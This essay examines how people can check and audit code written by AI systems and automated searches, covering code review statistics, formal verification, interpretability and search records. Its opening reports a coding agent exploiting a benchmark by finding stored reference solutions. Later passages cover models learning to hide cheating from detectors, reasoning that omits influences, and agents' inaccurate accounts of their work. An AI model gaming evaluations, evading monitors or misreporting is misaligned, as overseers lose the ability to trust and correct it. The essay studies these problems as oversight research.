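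Poolside, a company that develops coding models, tested its agent on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the agent found the reference solutions in the projects' stored history. Removing them was easy, but when the developers read more of the agent's work, they found further exploits. Changing the benchmark alone could not prevent some of these, because they relied on abilities the agent also needs for legitimate work, such as running commands and searching the web.

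If developers train a model to avoid being caught by a detector, the training rewards both honest work and cheating that the detector misses. METR raises this concern about future models, and says it would worry more if they showed much less misconduct, because they might only have learned to hide it. METR therefore considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable. A detector is more likely to keep working if developers do not use it to train or select models.

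## What people can check and understand

People discovered many of these exploits by reading code, so it matters whether a search produces something they can read. For its data-centre scheduler, Google could use either a rule that AlphaEvolve wrote as code or deep reinforcement learning, which would have had a neural network rank the machines. Novikov and colleagues report that Google chose the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for the comparison, so it is unclear how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

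The rule −(c + m + m/c + c/m) gives the processor share c and the memory share m equal weight, which a reader can check by swapping them and seeing that the score stays the same. A reader can also see that a job requesting no memory would make the rule divide by zero, so the surrounding code has to exclude such jobs. A network might have similar weaknesses, but engineers would have to find them by experiment. Borg limits the damage a bad rule could do, because it first selects the machines that can run the job and uses the rule only to rank them.

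### A circuit that nobody could fully explain

At the other extreme, Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip made of small cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. The search could change the 1,800 bits that configure a corner of 10 × 10 cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

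The circuit had no clock, and its cells react in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster tone repeats only every 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task impossible. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip with ten half-second tones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these made the circuit perform much worse, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

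Later measurements made the circuit harder to explain. It worked less well on another chip of the same type, and changes in temperature shifted the frequencies it could distinguish. It didn't work at all in a simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips. Whenever the input signal went high, the circuit settled into a fixed, inactive state within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed there until the signal fell. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output correctly reflected how long the signal had been high. One guess was that a stray capacitance charged slowly while the signal was high, but the measurements did not confirm it.

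Every high half of the input wave resets the circuit, so it is very unlikely to gradually develop a fault over a long run. An engineer could rely on this without knowing how the circuit measures time.

### Four tasks and three things to check

Checking an automatic change can involve four tasks:

- predicting what the program will do on an input nobody has tried
- explaining why it works
- verifying that it meets its specification
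- tracing where the change came from.

People may succeed at one of these and fail at another. The lookup table of ten sums is easy to predict and explain, but it fails the specification. A computer can verify AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices by checking 4,096 equations, but checking them doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough. Thompson had every bit of his circuit's configuration and could trace its ancestors, but he could not explain how it worked.

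People can attempt each task on the improved code, on the record of the search and on the network that proposed the change:

| Task | Improved code | Record of the search | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Read the code or run it | Estimate the score of another run, but rarely its program | Sample many answers to the same prompt |
| Explain | Work through the logic | Find the edits that raised the score | Study activity inside the network, with partial results |
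| Verify | Test it or prove it correct | Score the stored programs again | Test its behaviour, usually without a complete specification |
| Trace | Read the version history | Follow parents and prompts | Look for influential training data, which is very difficult |

### Code that operators can predict and repair

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes an experiment that applied several of these checks to controllers for a mobile network. Language models evolved the controllers, which are Python programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity between two services. One service is guaranteed 80 megabits per second, and the other gets whatever is left. If the first service's signal becomes very weak, no permitted share of the capacity can provide the guaranteed speed, so the best policy is to give most of its share to the other service.

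The best controller has 98 lines. It smooths the measured signal quality with

new average = 0.3 × latest reading + 0.7 × old average,

and releases capacity when the average is below 6.5 and at least two of the last three readings are below 6. If the reading drops from 15 to 5 and stays there, the average after k low readings is 5 + 10 × 0.7^k. That is 6.7 after five readings and 6.2 after six, so the controller should release capacity at the sixth. In a test, it did.

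Reading the code also revealed a fault in a controller that another model had written. At every step, a variable overwrote the decision to release capacity, so the controller could never carry it out. The controller's low score was a sign of a problem, but the cause could not be identified from the score alone. On real hardware, the controller kept an average of 86.6% of the capacity for the service with the weak signal.

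The researchers also tested a repair. In a simulation, they made the radio link 10% less efficient than the best controller assumed, and the share of missed speed targets rose from 2.4% to 79.9%. Changing one line to lower the assumed efficiency by 10% cut the share to 2.2%. They knew where to look because they had introduced the error themselves. In a more realistic test, they read five weaker controllers from a larger simulation and found a numerical mistake in each. One controller assumed that a unit of capacity could carry five times as much data as it could. Correcting that number raised the controller's worst-case score from 0.32 to 0.73, although the researchers measured this on the same simulated signals that had guided the search.

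Making the controller readable may have slightly reduced its performance. In the hardware test with a weak signal, the second service averaged 229 megabits per second under the evolved controller and 236 under a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each controller ran only once per condition, for about two minutes, so the 3% difference could be due to chance. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari did not test how well retraining would have adapted the network to the less efficient link.

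### Who reviews machine-written code

Readable code helps only if someone reads it, and at the company that Hao He and colleagues studied, reviewers could not keep up with the volume. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares who reviewed pull requests by agents and by people in the same projects. The percentages cover only pull requests with a recorded review:

| Reviewers | Written by agents | Written by people |
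|---|---|---|
| Only agents | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Agents and people | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, and people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% of their comments on code by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found that people often directed the agent instead of reviewing its code independently.

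Independent checks also seem rare in science. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' accounts of using an assistant mention running the code it wrote, but running a program once can't reveal that a plausible result is wrong. Only 3% mention automated tests, and 2% mention review by another person, though respondents may have left out some checks.

### How much time review takes

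Reviewing AI-generated code takes somewhat more effort. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The difference could come from the code itself or from reviewers' expectations of it.

An eye-tracking experiment separates these two explanations. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues had 32 software practitioners review four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by a language model. They swapped the labels between participants, so that the same lines appeared with and without one. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for a complex 25-line piece. Many said they had read it more thoroughly, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how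 closely someone reads, did not change. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found, so it does not show whether the extra time was useful.

Machine-written fixes can also slow down code review. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers saw patches a model had written in response to their comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. The delay disappeared when the patches were collapsed for reviewers but visible to the code's author.

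### What reviewers find and miss

Language models have become good at finding faults in other people's code. In the benchmark from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), human reviewers caught half the bugs before the change became part of the project, and the other half were found later. Claude Opus 5, which could list five suspected problems per change, found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found later, an average of 71.9%.

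The paper also reports that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the model together would catch 82.1%. The 50% comes from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1% is the half that people caught plus the 64.2% of the other half that the model caught. The model's results on the bugs people missed are the better evidence that automatic review is useful, because human review had already failed to catch them. But the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

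Large changes are harder for people to review. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects in *Does Order Matter?*. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. They also cite an experiment with 106 people, in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file listed than in the last.

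Files in pull requests with around ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix later, less likely than files in very small pull requests. Files with more review comments were no less likely to need a fix. Complex files probably attract both comments and bugs, so the finding about comments does not prove that reviewing is useless. Rahman and colleagues did not separate human-written from machine-written code, but an agent can easily produce a change with dozens of files.

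### Whether machine-written code is worse

Comparisons of finished code have mixed results. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found that code from three language models was simpler and more repetitive than human code but had more high-risk security flaws. The human code had more problems that make it hard to maintain. The models, which included ChatGPT and DeepSeek-Coder, are now old.

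*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced later bugs to the changes that introduced them and found no higher risk of defects in changes that agents helped write. This is encouraging, although people may give agents easier work.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, tested whether AI assistants affect the maintainability of code. Developers working without AI extended code that others had written with or without an assistant. The trial found no reliable evidence that using the assistant made the code easier or harder to extend, and the original developer's skill mattered more. People directed the assistants in that trial, so the result may not apply to programs produced by a long automatic search.

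### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Formal verification doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. For an optimised program, the simplest specification is often the old program, and verification then means proving that the two always give the same result. Suppose a function returns the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number x, and a search proposes a version without a branch:

```
old:  if x < 0: return -x
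      otherwise: return x

new:  m = x >> 31
      return (x XOR m) - m
```

The operation `x >> 31` fills all 32 bits with copies of the sign bit, which makes m equal to −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise. If m is 0, XOR changes nothing and the new version returns x. If m is −1, XOR flips every bit, which gives −x − 1. Subtracting −1 then gives −x, so the two versions agree in both cases.

A type of program called a solver can do this automatically. It translates both versions into logical formulas about the 32 bits of x and searches for a value of x that makes their results differ. If it finds one, the programmer has a failing test case. If it proves that none exists, the versions agree on all 4.3 billion inputs. It may also run out of time without settling the question.

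Loops make proofs harder because they can run any number of times. A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true after every pass. For the summing function `total`, the invariant is that s = i(i + 1)/2 after the pass that adds i. Finding invariants has traditionally required an expert, but a language model can suggest them and a proof checker can test each suggestion. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof, provided the checker works. Rice's theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every program, but a method could still succeed often.

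In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested how often models could write a program and prove that it met a formal specification, using 12,504 specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three systems for writing programs with machine-checked proofs. The tasks were not the same in all three, so the rates don't directly compare the systems. On an older Dafny benchmark, where the model is given the program and only has to complete the proof, the best rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Current models probably do better on the newer tasks too, but most of these programs are much smaller than a library such as NumPy.

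### When the specification is wrong

The two absolute-value functions are equivalent, but both can be wrong for one input. Signed 32-bit integers range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the absolute value of the smallest one does not fit. On a chip whose arithmetic wraps around, both functions return −2,147,483,648. A proof that they are equivalent still holds, because the new program returns the same wrong answer as the old one.

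Writing a new specification creates other opportunities for mistakes. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give the example of a function that should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A model wrote this condition for its output: if the function returns true, the list must contain two unequal numbers that are closer than the threshold. The condition has two faults:

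- A function that always returns false satisfies it.
- For the list 2, 2, the correct answer is true, because the distance is zero. The condition rejects that answer because the two numbers are equal.

The experiment tested whether 86 Python programmers could recognise such faults. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a condition that might or might not describe it correctly. They judged 74% of the correct conditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

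Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Compared with accurate explanations, poor ones lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42%. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the conditions. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why people would be better at spotting those that remain. The result is a problem for any plan in which people review only a short specification and leave the program to a proof checker.

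### What the search record can establish

A complete record makes it fairly easy to trace the final program back to its parents, its prompts and every earlier score, and anyone with the evaluator can score the stored programs again. To make their record trustworthy, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari fixed the prompt and the criteria for success before the search began, stored every response before scoring it, and planted known faults to check that their error detectors worked. Before running the winning controller on real equipment, they compared its hash, a short value calculated from the file, with that of the program the search had selected. Any change to the file in between would almost certainly have changed the hash.

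A record of a program's earlier versions can also help explain how it works. The record for Thompson's circuit included the first ancestor that responded to the tone's frequency. That ancestor had the same logic diagram as its predecessor, which counted against one possible explanation, that very short pulses were circulating in the wiring.

Records are less useful for prediction, because the same prompt usually produces a different program each time. A record also loses some of its value if a company withdraws the commercial model it used, since nobody can then rerun the old prompts. Records also contain only the model's inputs and outputs, not the computation between them.

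### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's output from the activity inside it. Researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts or steps in a calculation, then strengthen or weaken them and observe how the output changes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the size of the sum while another calculated its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

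Explaining why a model proposed a particular program would be much harder. A program may contain thousands of tokens, each depending on all the earlier ones, so explaining one token is only a small part of the task. Tracing the idea to its source is also difficult, because training spreads each example's influence over billions of weights.

Interpretability may be more useful for narrow questions, such as whether a pattern associated with cheating was active while the model wrote a certain line. If it was, an auditor would have a reason to examine that line. The absence of the pattern would not establish that the program is correct, because a model can make mistakes without cheating.

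### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than a network's internal activity. It can reveal a plan to game the evaluator, but it may also leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

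What coding agents tell developers is also imperfect evidence. *Between the Commits* (2026) measured the accuracy of agents' statements during the development of a program written entirely by AI. About 6% of their statements about checkable facts contained an error. A response often contains several statements, which raises its chance of including an error. If it contains four independent statements, each with a 6% chance of being wrong, that chance is 22%. In the study, 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex contained at least one inaccurate part. A developer can check a claim such as "this function has two callers" by searching the code, but has no comparable way to check a claim about why the model chose one design over another.

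### The case for ordinary code

Tested code is arguably easier to audit than most learned systems, even if a network wrote it. A version-control system stores every change, so engineers can see which lines differ, run the old and new versions side by side, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. They don't need to know why the model proposed a change, just as they don't need to know exactly how a colleague came up with an idea. AlphaEvolve's change to Google's chip circuit was in Verilog, the language chip designers already use. Novikov and colleagues say this makes the change easier to trust and adopt.

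The argument is strongest for a short program with a complete specification. It is weaker for a long program, because few people would read all of it. When Liang and colleagues told their agent to prefer bold rewrites, its contest programs averaged 1,771 lines. Code that calls a language model is harder to check, even when it is short. Anyone can read a coding agent's scaffold to see which files the agent may edit and which commands it may run, but the scaffold does not determine which of those commands the model will issue. An auditor therefore also has to test the agent with the model it will use, and test it again when the model changes.
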